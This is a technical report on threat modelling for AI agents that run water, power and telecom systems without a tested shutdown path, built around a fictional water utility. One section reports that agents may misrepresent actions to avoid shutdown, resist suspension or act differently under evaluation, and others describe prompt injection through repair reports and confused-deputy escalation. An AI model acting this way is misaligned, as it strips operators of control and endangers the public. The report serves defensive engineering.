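# Threat modelling for AI agents that run critical infrastructure without a safe shutdown path

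## What it means for an agent to lack a safe shutdown path

Critical infrastructure consists of systems that a population cannot go without for long, such as drinking water, electricity, transport and telecommunications. Engineers have automated large parts of it over decades. A plant operator can usually switch off a piece of automation and run the equipment by hand, but it is less certain that they could do the same with an AI agent.

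An *agent* is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan and take actions through tools, accounts or equipment. Suppose a water company uses an agent to keep its reservoirs full, and a year later wants to stop it. Someone must know which programs and accounts to shut off, what the pumps will do in the next hour, and who will run them afterwards. A *safe shutdown path* is the tested sequence of steps from the decision to stop an agent to a safe state under other control. Some deployments have no such sequence, and others have only an untested one on paper, which does not count.

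### The basic terms

Most language-model agents have the same parts. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, lists them in guidance on agentic AI written with five American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies: a large language model (a program trained on text that can read instructions and write replies), external tools, outside sources of data, a memory and a planning routine. Some agents can also start sub-agents and hand them parts of a job. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together in a loop: the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory and begins again, until it meets a termination condition. An agent that drafts an outage report can stop when the report is done, but keeping a reservoir full is a continuous job, so an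 agent assigned to it has no point at which its loop would end by itself.

*Operational technology* (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. It includes the controller that opens a breaker at a substation but not the electricity billing database.

*Ownership* here means an agent's standing responsibility for a function, with the accounts, credentials and budget to carry it out. It does not mean legal title. An agent owns maintenance scheduling if it decides each night which power lines go out of service for repair, books the crews and pays them. An agent that only answers a dispatcher's questions about a line does not own any function.

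*Persistence* covers whatever keeps an agent or its effects going over time: memory, scheduled jobs, sub-agents, copies and standing orders. If an agent programs a plant's control system on Monday to open valves on Friday, the valves will open even if the agent is no longer running.

A *safe state* is a condition in which the physical system can remain for a stated time without serious harm. The stated time is important but easy to leave out. For example, a town with a full water tower and its pumps switched off is in a safe state only until the tower runs low.

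This report uses two methods for finding problems in advance. A *threat model* is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and what would result. For a city's traffic signals, one entry might be a forged roadworks notice that leads an agent to re-time the junctions around a hospital. A *hazard analysis* starts from the losses to be avoided and works back to the conditions and commands that could cause them. For the same signals, the analyst would start with ambulances stuck in traffic and ask which signal timings could cause that, including timings an agent chose for good reasons with no attacker involved.

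### Where AI sits in an industrial network

Engineers commonly map industrial networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, published guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in operational technology (OT). The guidance uses the model to show where AI is already used or could be.

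| Level | What it contains | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Supplies the data on which predictive models train |
| 1 | Local controllers for one process or line | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens for one process | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
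| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and business data |

Machine learning models, which learn a relationship from data and use it to predict or decide, typically appear at levels 0 to 3. The agencies say large language models typically appear at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the OT network.

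"Typically" describes common practice, and nothing in the Purdue model stops an agent at level 4 from affecting lower levels. It may hold a password for a level 2 system. Even without one, it may be responsible for buying treatment chemicals, and a plant can then run out of chlorine because of an agent that never touched a controller. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI system no lasting access to it. Those designs block access by password but don't address purchasing, so an agent's level in the model is a poor guide to how much depends on it.

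### Two problems under one name

"No safe shutdown path" can mean that nobody can stop the agent, because the shutdown order fails, reaches only part of the agent, or comes from someone whose account lacks permission to give it. It can also mean that anyone can stop the agent within a second, but doing so causes harm because the physical process depends on what the agent was doing.

The distinction matters in practice because the two problems have conflicting remedies. If nobody can stop the agent, the owner wants a shutdown method that is fast, complete and out of the agent's reach, such as cancelling every credential it holds. If stopping the agent causes harm, that method would cause the accident. The owner then wants a gradual handover, in which the agent keeps working while people or simpler machines take over its duties one by one. But a gradual handover also gives a misbehaving agent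 more time to act. A utility that only installs an emergency button has addressed the first problem and may have made the second worse.

Many conventional controllers would also cause harm if someone abruptly shut them off. Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with control systems whose failure can hurt people, exists largely for that reason, and much of the method for dealing with agents comes from it. But an engineer can know less in advance about what an agent will control. A conventional controller has fixed outputs, so someone can list them and decide what each should do when the controller stops. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that agents, unlike traditional automation, can create new sequences of actions, call on outside tools and change their tactics while running. A list made on the day an agent is installed may therefore be wrong a month later.

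### Five ways a path can be missing

**The stop does not reach every process or copy.** *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a guest column by Gleb Tsipursky in Water Online, states this requirement in its title. Closing the agent's main program does not by itself cancel its scheduled jobs, its sub-agents or the orders it has placed with other systems. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, a procurement agent receives broad access at deployment, and other agents come to rely on its outputs over time. If the owner stopped that agent, its past decisions would still affect the others.

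**The physical system is left in a dangerous condition.** The agent stops as intended, but the equipment keeps the agent's last settings, or is left with none, while demand, weather or water quality changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They also warn that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, which existing safety procedures will not cover until someone revises them.

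**Nobody can take over.** The *fallback* is the people, simpler automation or equipment that take over when the agent stops. Its usefulness depends on two durations. *Takeover time* runs from the first sign of trouble until the fallback has control. *Process safety time* runs from a failure to the harm it causes if nobody acts. If the first sign comes with the failure, takeover time, including any delay in noticing the sign, must be shorter than process safety time.

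Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a presentation from South Korea's public water company, reports that human operators needed over 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in raw water, because they had to run laboratory tests and consult reference tables before changing the chemical dose. Shin offers this as a reason to automate, but it is also a rough minimum for any manual fallback at such a plant, and it describes operators who did the work every day. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so the takeover time that a utility measures in the first year may be too optimistic by the fifth.

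**Nobody has the authority to stop the agent, or nothing alerts them that they should.** A night operator may see the chlorine reading fall but have no permission to suspend the agent, because the account belongs to the IT department or the vendor. In other cases, someone has permission but nothing prompts them to use it. The agencies caution that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Logs may not reveal the problem either. In the procurement scenario, an attacker takes over the agent's privileges and uses them to approve payments, and the records look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want AI actions logged under an identity distinct from any person's or ordinary machine's. They also tell operators to demand terms from vendors that let the operator disable AI features.

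**The agent works against the stop.** ASD's ACSC and its partners write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which can include an agent misrepresenting its actions to avoid shutdown. They cite no case from a utility. An agent could also work against a stop without deceiving anyone, which seems at least as relevant to infrastructure. For example, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. Similarly, an agent whose owner scores it on uninterrupted supply could come to treat its own suspension as an interruption. The agencies add that language-model agents may behave differently while under evaluation, so a successful stop drill may not prove that the agent will stop in normal operation.

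A deployment can have several of these problems at once, and one can hide another. For instance, if the night operator has no authority to stop the agent, the utility may never find out that a stop would have left half the scheduled jobs in place.

### How far agents have reached into control by late 2026

No operator has publicly documented a language-model agent in full live control of a water, power, transport or telecommunications system. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but they name no operator. Al-Refai and colleagues write more cautiously that such systems are "increasingly proposed" for critical domains.

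Some narrow learned controllers already run physical equipment. K-water completed a pilot of one at its Hwaseong treatment plant in April 2022, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. Shin describes how it works. Sensors report flow, turbidity, temperature and other readings. Every one to five minutes, statistical models such as random forests (which combine the answers of many decision trees) compute new control values. These values control inlet valves, coagulant and chlorine dosing, mixer speeds, sludge collectors, filter schedules and ozone injection across eight treatment processes. For dosing, the software first sorts the incoming water into one of ten types and then predicts how much chemical it needs.

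Shin lists 43 metropolitan plants as established nationwide after an expansion from 2022 to 2024, but does not say how many run all eight processes automatically. Outside visitors to Hwaseong support the general picture, though a tour is weaker evidence than an audit. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) reported after a tour that AI runs the major treatment processes there, and Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded minimal human involvement in the dosing rates at the plant, which has 25 employees.

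The word "agent" causes confusion here. Yokogawa (2025), a maker of industrial control systems, announced "autonomous control AI agents" at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they directly control the removal of acid gas. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score, in this case on a simulator of the plant. They are not language models. Yokogawa reports 10 to 15 per cent less use of amine and steam and significantly less manual intervention by operators, with a detailed evaluation still under way. It connected the controllers to the plant's existing control system to use that system's safety functions. Yokogawa does not say whether those functions amount to a *protection layer*, a safeguard that can prevent the harm by itself, independently of the cause and of the other safeguards. In power, Xinhua Silk Road's *State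 Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a pilot of a reinforcement-learning dispatch agent on the local grid of one Chinese county.

A controller of this sort cannot open an account or hand its work to a copy. If the dosing model at Hwaseong is stopped, something else must supply the dosing figure every few minutes. The likely problem is therefore a harmful shutdown or a fallback that has not been practised enough, and an agent that nobody can stop is unlikely.

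Language-model systems in power control rooms mostly advise. The furthest along of those publicly documented is at the California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes several cooperating agents, already in production, that review more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night. Human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system, so the performance figures deserve some caution. The claim about human authority is more credible, because a vendor has little reason to understate how much its product may do alone.

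Other products also leave human operators in control. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from an American national laboratory, presents eGridGPT, which combines language models with grid simulations to give operators recommendations. Emerson (2026) sells agents for power and water plants that recommend actions while operators "always retain command". China Daily (2025) describes an AI-powered "virtual chief dispatcher" that helped a human dispatcher with a tripping fault a few hours after a typhoon made landfall.

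The clearest exception is in telecommunications. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, built on Google's Gemini language models, has run on the company's live German mobile network since November 2025. Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience with Agentic AI* that it autonomously triggered over 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. The company's launch announcement, also by Geelen, describes a chain of agents. One searches public sources for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd's traffic and monitors the load in real time. A third applies a fix, such as reallocating network resources or changing a configuration, and records the outcome.

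Deutsche Telekom has used a language-model agent that acts on live infrastructure without a person approving each step, though its scope is narrow. During the 2026 Carnival season it covered around 130 events served by 611 mobile sites, and only five sites reached peak load and needed adjustment. The company planned a wider successor, MINDR, with first production releases due later in 2026. MINDR's agents would coordinate with one another to diagnose and repair faults across the radio, transport and core parts of the network. A stop order would have to reach all of them.

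## Describing the deployment: what the agent holds, what keeps it running and what depends on it

An operator who wants to be able to stop an agent first needs to write three inventories. The authority inventory lists what the agent can do, the persistence inventory lists what would carry on if someone stopped it, and the dependence inventory lists what would then fail. The contract and the vendor's diagrams are not enough because they describe the agent as the operator bought it. A year later, it may hold more accounts and more people may rely on it.

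### A fictional water utility

The worked example from here on is an invented water utility. It supplies 200,000 people, who each use 240 litres a day, for a total of 48,000 m³. Demand averages 2,000 m³ an hour and peaks at 3,200 m³ an hour. The utility has 14 pumping stations and 8,000 m³ of usable storage. If no pumps ran, the storage would last four hours at average demand or two and a half hours at peak.

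A year ago the utility put a language-model agent in charge of scheduling pumps, dosing chlorine and ordering treatment chemicals. The agent may choose the chlorine dose only within limits that the utility's engineers set. It can also start sub-agents on the vendor's cloud when it needs help, for instance to forecast demand before a public holiday.

Official advice is against a deployment like this. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and ASD's ACSC, says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and chlorine dosing is at least close to a safety decision. The example assumes that the utility went ahead anyway, because operators most need these methods where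 such an agent is already deployed.

### Authority: what the agent can do

The authority inventory has one entry for each account or credential the agent can use. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint about agents that keep running from one task to the next, recommends limiting authority by resource, type of action, time, budget and risk, and keeping it revocable from outside the agent. The same headings work for the inventory. The utility's purchasing entry would read: treatment chemicals only; may place orders but not change contracts; no expiry date; up to €5,000 an order. Writing this out shows that spending is limited per order but not per month, so the agent could place ten €5,000 orders in a day.

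An entry should also state how each limit is enforced. If the dosing controller refuses any dose above the maximum, the limit holds whatever the agent does, but a maximum that appears only in the agent's written instructions holds only as long as the agent follows them. Shkolnikov argues for keeping limits outside the agent, so that it may attempt anything within its task while a system it cannot alter decides which attempts go through.

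An agent can usually do more than it was given permission to do. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, distinguish granted authority from reachable authority, and suggest reconstructing the latter from active access tokens, delegated credentials, cached sessions and the state of the system that checks permissions. Other agents can extend this reachable authority. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies. They consider language-model agents particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. If the utility's agent lacks permission to take pumps out of service, but a separate maintenance agent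 has that permission and acts on its requests, the authority inventory for the utility's agent should include taking pumps out of service.

The power to delegate or change permissions needs its own entry, because using it can make every other entry out of date. ASD's ACSC and its partners want operators to forbid agents from changing their own privileges. They also want operators to forbid unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants, so that someone can trace a sub-agent's permission back to the person who first allowed it.

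### How authority grows after approval

The procurement scenario in the same agencies' May 2026 guidance shows how an agent's authority can grow without anyone adding a permission, as other agents come to rely on it. An organisation gives a purchasing agent access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker later gets in through a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and takes over its privileges.

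The scenario is invented, but the same thing could happen without an attacker. When the agent was approved, it had access to finance, email and contracts. A year later its access list may be the same, but its outputs now also steer every agent that trusts them. An annual review that only compared the two access lists would miss this, so the reviewer would also have to ask who acts on the agent's outputs without checking them.

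Agents also accumulate permissions through routine approvals. *Pincer* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' access to resources, points out that users rarely revoke permissions they granted under a deadline, and that repeated requests make them scrutinise each one less. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that individually reasonable additions can together give an agent more authority than it should have. A reviewer who only checks whether each addition was reasonable would miss that excess.

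Yu and colleagues offer a way to measure the excess. They call it privilege creep when a permission remains usable after its last justified use. For each step *t* of a task, let *Aₜ* be the set of permissions the agent could use and *Pₜ* the set that the step requires. Capability-step exposure (CSE) adds up the unneeded permissions over all steps:

CSE = Σₜ |Aₜ ∖ Pₜ|

An agent might read a file, change a configuration and send a message, with each step needing a different permission. If the owner grants all three permissions at the start and never revokes them, two are unneeded at every step, so exposure is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the owner grants each permission when the agent first needs it but never revokes it, exposure is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires with its step, exposure is zero. Granting permissions later halves the total but doesn't reduce privilege creep (permissions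 kept after their step), which contributes 3 in both cases without revocation.

The paper's replay of 12 constructed workflows showed the same pattern, which follows from the definitions. In a small live test, a language model handled a simulated mail task that included a planted message with a request to send a second email to an outsider. The email went out in all nine runs where the model still had permission to send after it no longer needed it, and in none of the three runs where the permission had expired. The paper presents this only as one reproducible case.

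Unlike agents whose tasks end after a few steps, the utility's agent runs indefinitely, so a leftover permission stays until someone removes it. Suppose engineers let the agent edit the dosing controller's configuration during a two-week commissioning period that began 52 weeks ago, and nobody revoked the permission. It has added 350 capability-days of exposure since commissioning ended. This count understates the risk because the configuration includes the chlorine limits, so the agent can change the limits that are supposed to constrain it. No current job uses the permission, so the utility can revoke it the day it is found.

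The measure assumes that someone has a list of the permissions each step requires. Yu and colleagues wrote those lists themselves, but a utility will rarely have them. A practical substitute is to check when the agent last used each permission. However, a reviewer who relied only on those dates would remove permissions the agent may rarely need, such as permission to switch to a reserve well in a drought.

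### Persistence: what carries on after a stop

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) lists scheduled jobs, sub-agents, memory, programs the agent launched and configurations it changed among the things that can outlive it. Lu writes about testing agents before release, when the tester can usually shut down the whole environment. A water utility can't do that without cutting off supply, so it needs the list even more. Each entry in the persistence inventory should record who or what started the item, where it runs, which permission it uses, whether it ends by itself and who can cancel it.

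Some entries cannot be cancelled from the control room. After the utility's agent stops, an operator can overwrite the start and stop times that the pumping stations still hold for the rest of the day, but only the supplier can withdraw the chemical orders it has already received. More generally, Lu writes that a shutdown covers only activity still under the operator's control and cannot necessarily undo an effect on someone else's system.

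Stopping the agent can also set off new activity. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. This can happen without anyone intending to make the agent hard to stop. Cloud services commonly restart programs that fail, and the utility's vendor does this for the agent. If the regular signal stops, the vendor's system starts a new copy, as it would after a crash. An operator who shut down the agent during a dosing fault would have it back within minutes, with the same credentials and memory. Lu proposes disabling whatever the lost signal triggers before stopping the agent, which is possible only if someone has written the trigger down.

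Each sub-agent instance needs its own entry because it can keep running after someone terminates the agent that launched it. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend an identity scheme that distinguishes individual instances as well as types of agent. If five running sub-agents share the single entry "Forecasting sub-agent", an operator who finds and stops one could reasonably believe that none are left.

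### Why stopping one instance may not stop the agent

Shkolnikov proposes four variables for describing an agent that continues across tasks. *Persistence* is what keeps it operating. *Adaptation* is whether experience after deployment can change its behaviour. *Reach* covers the models, tools, networks, accounts and physical systems that its behaviour can affect. *Interaction* is how people and other agents become part of the environment it responds to.

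For the utility's agent, persistence includes the vendor's restart service and the stored memory. The agent adapts by keeping notes on how each station behaves and reading them before it plans, although the underlying model does not change between updates. Its reach extends from the 14 stations to the chemical supplier. Interaction includes the operators' corrections and the maintenance agent's messages. These variables also affect one another. Because the agent's memory persists, a mistake in its notes about one station recurs every day and affects every pump within reach, whereas it would matter little in an agent that started afresh each morning.

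The paper's experiment simulates a body moving in a dish that contains food. A very small controller, with 20 adjustable numbers, steers the body for a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When the controller expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. No controller receives a reward or an instruction to find food, yet in the worlds where sensing helped, the population came to steer by the food signal. Shkolnikov then reversed the left and right food signals. Populations that could still change recovered in all three runs, while populations with frozen controllers spent less than one per cent of their time near food.

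Every controller in this experiment expires, and the behaviour continues without it. Shkolnikov infers that, with replication, stopping one instance is different from stopping the whole process, just as a distributed computer system can carry on without any particular machine. The paper marks the shutdown risk as "not tested", and a controller with 20 numbers has little in common with a language-model agent. The comparison with distributed systems supports the inference better, since engineers build those systems so that losing one machine does not interrupt the service.

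The persistence inventory should therefore list the instances now running and whatever could produce another, which at the utility means the restart service, the stored memory, the credentials a new copy would use and the account that pays for the vendor's computing. If the operator stops every running copy but leaves these in place, the agent can return.

None of the four variables covers the harm that successfully stopping the agent might cause. Interaction covers how people and other agents influence the agent, but not how they rely on it, so that reliance needs a separate inventory.

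### Dependence: what fails without the agent

The dependence inventory lists the services, staff and other agents that use the agent's work. For each one, it should state what happens when that work stops, how soon, and what would replace it. Under Lu's rule, if a service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops. If the inventory lists no replacement for an entry, the operator therefore cannot yet stop the agent safely.

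A list of dependencies is more useful with times, because dependencies fail at different speeds. If the utility's agent stopped at noon, the pumps would follow the timetable already loaded, and staff might not notice anything until demand differed from the morning's forecast. By the next day, the pumps would have no timetable. The chemical stock might last for weeks, but the purchasing staff stopped counting it when the agent took over the orders, so the first sign of a shortage could be an empty tank. People who list dependencies from memory tend to include the pumps but forget the stock count.

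Skills are harder to list than equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety-critical information if the AI misses it, and may misread its outputs. They suggest training staff to check those outputs by other means, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. A useful inventory entry therefore records who ran which station by hand and when, because "operators have manual training" is too vague. If the latest date is before the agent was deployed, the skill has probably started to lapse. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain such skills, and this would also supply recent dates for the inventory.

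The same applies to equipment that only the fallback would use. A hand control panel may look intact after a year without use and still fail when an operator needs it. Staffing also belongs in the description. If a pump scheduler retired and the utility relied on the agent instead of hiring a replacement, it lost a fallback that no equipment list would show.

### The utility's three inventories

The table gives the utility's inventories in short form, at the end of the agent's first year.

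| Inventory | Entry | Gap or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Writes start and stop times for pumps at all 14 stations | The account has no expiry date |
| Authority | Sets the chlorine dose within limits held in the dosing controller | A leftover commissioning permission lets the agent edit the limits; revoke it now |
| Authority | Orders chemicals, up to €5,000 an order | No monthly limit |
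| Authority | Starts sub-agents on the vendor's cloud | Sub-agents log in with the agent's own credential |
| Authority | Can ask the maintenance agent to take a pump out of service | The maintenance agent does not check who approved the request |
| Persistence | Pump times already loaded for the rest of the day | Stations follow them after a stop |
| Persistence | Latest chlorine dose setting | Stays in the controller until someone changes it |
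| Persistence | Chemical orders already sent | Only the supplier can withdraw them |
| Persistence | Memory, including notes on each station | Any new copy will read it |
| Persistence | Vendor's restart service | Starts a new copy when the agent's signal ceases; only the vendor can disable it |
| Persistence | Nightly job that exports meter readings | Nobody knows who set it up or who uses it |
| Dependence | Water for 200,000 people | With no pump running, storage lasts 4 hours at average demand and 2.5 at peak |
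| Dependence | Maintenance agent, which plans repairs around the pump timetable | Has no other source for the timetable |
| Dependence | Purchasing staff, who no longer count chemical stock | A shortage may go unnoticed |
| Dependence | Night shift of one operator | Has never scheduled all 14 stations by hand |
| Dependence | Hand controls at the stations | Nobody has tested them at 3 of the 14 since the agent took over |

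Some problems appear only when someone reads the entries together. Cancelling the agent's credential would also cut off its sub-agents, which is useful in an emergency. But the utility could not cut off a single faulty sub-agent without also stopping pump scheduling. Stopping the agent at night would leave one operator with a job they have never done, while the vendor's system tried to restart the agent.

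### Checking the inventories and spotting a bad one

*Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies, explains how operators can build a "definitive record", a continually updated description of an OT system. The record draws on design documents, configuration files, network monitoring and staff, who may be the only source for undocumented changes. The agencies prefer passive monitoring because active scanning can freeze or crash older devices. The systems to document first include those with outside connections that can change settings or control the process directly. The utility's link to its vendor's cloud is one such connection.

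The UK NCSC also asks whether each piece of information is complete, matches what the engineers know, agrees with other sources and is recent enough to trust. Many organisations will have little to start from. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025) cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that only 42 per cent of 620 IT and cyber security practitioners reported having an asset inventory programme. The survey was not limited to utilities. An inventory of agents is also harder to keep than an inventory of machines, because an agent's sub-agents may exist for only an hour.

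The clearest warning sign is a shared credential. If the agent, its sub-agents and two engineers all use one account, nobody can tell from the log which of them changed a dose, or revoke the agent's access without locking out the engineers. Sharing also makes theft of the credential more damaging. Reid and colleagues want each agent to have its own identity, linked to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour.

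A job without an owner, such as the utility's nightly export, is nearly as bad. Staff will hesitate to cancel it because something might depend on it, so they will probably leave it running at every clean-up. They would have to guess whether anything depends on it during a shutdown. Lu notes that a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated work when task records are incomplete.

If every entry in the inventory carries the date of installation, someone copied the entries from the project documents and has not checked them since. If the inventory lists many accounts but few people, the IT department probably wrote it alone. It is also a bad sign if the agent supplied the list of its own jobs or can edit it. Lu requires that agents be unable to modify the records that a shutdown relies on.

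The most direct check is to compare the inventory with what is running. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, periodically reconciling it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. At the utility, denying access immediately could stop a sub-agent whose forecast the pump timetable depends on that afternoon. An unlisted agent may have unlisted dependants, so the operator should find out what relies on it before cutting it off, unless it is already doing harm.

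## Listing threats from attackers and from the agent itself

The three inventories show what the utility's agent can do, what would outlast it and who relies on it, but not how any of this could go wrong. To work that out, security engineers usually draw the system, check each part against a short list of problems, work out how an attacker could combine those problems, and then compare the result with catalogues of known attacks. Engineers using these methods assume there is an attacker, but an agent can also do harm without one, so an analyst needs other questions to find those cases.

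### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows the people and organisations outside a system, the programs inside it, the places where it stores data, and the data that moves between them, drawn as arrows. The analyst then adds *trust boundaries*, which are lines that data crosses when it passes from one party's control to another's, or from a less protected system to a more protected one. At the utility, one boundary separates the vendor's cloud from the utility's network. Another separates office systems from the controllers at the pumping stations, and a third separates the repair contractors, who file their reports online, from the maintenance database.

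The analyst can draw much of the diagram from the inventories. Each authority entry becomes an arrow leaving the agent, and most persistence entries become a store or a program. But the inventories don't list what the agent reads, so the analyst has to add the reservoir levels, demand figures, repair records, supplier emails and the agent's own notes.

Incoming arrows need more attention than in ordinary software, because a language model may treat any text it reads as an instruction. A *prompt injection* attack exploits this by hiding a command in material the agent will read. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies point out that some tools can also send instructions back to the model. So if the agent requests a weather forecast, the diagram needs one arrow for the request and another for the reply, which crosses a trust boundary on its way in.

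A diagram shows only the connections that somebody knew about when they drew it, so it makes sense to redraw it whenever the agent gains a new tool or source of data. Because the utility's sub-agents are short-lived, it makes more sense to draw them as one kind of program, with the credential they share.

### Checking each part with STRIDE

Microsoft engineers devised the STRIDE checklist in the late 1990s and named it after the initials of its six kinds of threat. The analyst considers all six for each program, store and arrow, starting with the arrows that cross a trust boundary.

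| Threat | Meaning | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | An intruder with the agent's credential sends pump times in its name |
| Tampering | Changing data or software | Someone alters repair records in the maintenance database |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | The log cannot show whether the agent or a sub-agent changed a dose |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data | The agent's notes leak and show which stations have weak pumps |
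| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | A flood of false alarms keeps the agent replanning, so the timetable is late |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A contractor who may only file reports gets a pump taken out of service through the maintenance agent |

STRIDE takes little effort and is thorough. An analyst who considers repudiation for every arrow will find the shared credential even if nobody thought of it as a security problem. But each of the six threats is a breach of a security property, so none applies when the agent uses its own credential to send a timetable that it is allowed to send but that is wrong. STPA, a form of hazard analysis, is better suited to that case because analysts use it to look for commands that could lead to a loss even when nobody has broken in.

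In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) object that STRIDE treats a system's architecture as fixed and describes an agent's reasoning poorly. Repeating the analysis when the system changes would partly answer the first objection. The second is harder to answer, because an analyst can use STRIDE to identify that a repair record might be false, but not to predict what the agent would do after reading it.

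### An attack tree: from a false repair record to a wrong timetable

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions that would achieve it below. At some points the attacker needs every condition on the next level, and at others any one is enough. This tree starts from the tampering example in the table.

- **Goal: the stations run a timetable that delivers too little water.** The attacker needs all three of these conditions:
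  - False maintenance data reaches the agent. Any one of these routes is enough:
    - Someone with a contractor's login files false repair records.
    - A contractor's report contains a hidden instruction, and the maintenance agent follows it.
    - Someone alters the notes on each station in the agent's memory.
  - The agent plans around the false data without checking it against anything else.
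  - Nobody corrects the timetable before storage runs low.

The tree helps in deciding where to put a safeguard. Better passwords for contractors would block only one of the three routes. A separate program that compared every "out of service" record with the pump's own running signal, and held back any timetable based on a record that didn't match, would interrupt all three. The check has to be outside the agent, since an agent that accepts a false record may also accept a false explanation for the mismatch.

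The last condition depends on time. Suppose the false records remove enough pumps from the timetable to cut average delivery from 2,000 to 1,500 m³ an hour. Storage then drains by 500 m³ an hour, so a full 8,000 m³ would last 16 hours. The operator has longer to react than if every pump stopped, but the slower fall in the reservoirs is also easier to miss. Stopping the agent at that point would not help by itself, because the night operator would still have to overwrite the times already loaded at the stations.

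Deleting the false records might not end the problem either. If the agent has written "pump 2 at station 9 is unreliable" in its notes, it will keep avoiding that pump. Zambare and colleagues tested something similar by tampering with the log of past events that a prototype agent used as memory while monitoring a computer network. The agent adapted badly, its updates arrived late and its computing load rose. The experiment shows that false history can degrade an agent's later behaviour, but it involved no physical equipment and gives little idea of how large the effect would be at a utility.

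An attack tree covers only the goals that analysts thought to put at the top. It also encourages them to assume an attacker is behind every branch, even though a contractor who types the wrong station number could produce the same timetable as an attacker could.

### Comparing the tree with catalogues of known attacks

Once the tree exists, the analyst can check its branches against published catalogues and add any missing routes. The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts attackers' behaviour into *tactics*, or short-term aims, and *techniques*, or ways of achieving them. A separate matrix covers industrial control systems. According to *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS as Common Lexicon*, from WaterISAC, the American water sector's body for sharing security information, this matrix includes aims that attackers would not have on an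 office network, such as impairing process control and inhibiting the functions that respond to a fault. One technique is suppressing an alarm, which suggests a branch for the utility's tree in which the attacker hides the falling reservoir level from the night operator.

The current version of MITRE ATT&CK is 20, dated 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques in the industrial matrix, along with new campaigns that cover attacks on American water utilities. MITRE put this release's AI-related techniques in the matrix for business networks, not the industrial one. Analysing an agent that runs on the office network and schedules pumps therefore requires both matrices.

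MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as based on real-world observations. This makes its entries credible, but it also means that attacks nobody has yet observed are missing. Attacks on an agent like the utility's are probably missing too, because no agent of that kind has been publicly documented.

So far, attackers who use AI seem to rely on known methods. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* describes an intruder with no demonstrated OT expertise who got into a water utility's office network and, with AI assistance, was pursuing a route to its OT within hours. The attempt failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos, the industrial security company that investigated, found no new industrial attack techniques. The catalogue would have been as useful against this intruder as against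 a human expert, but the utility would have had less time to use it.

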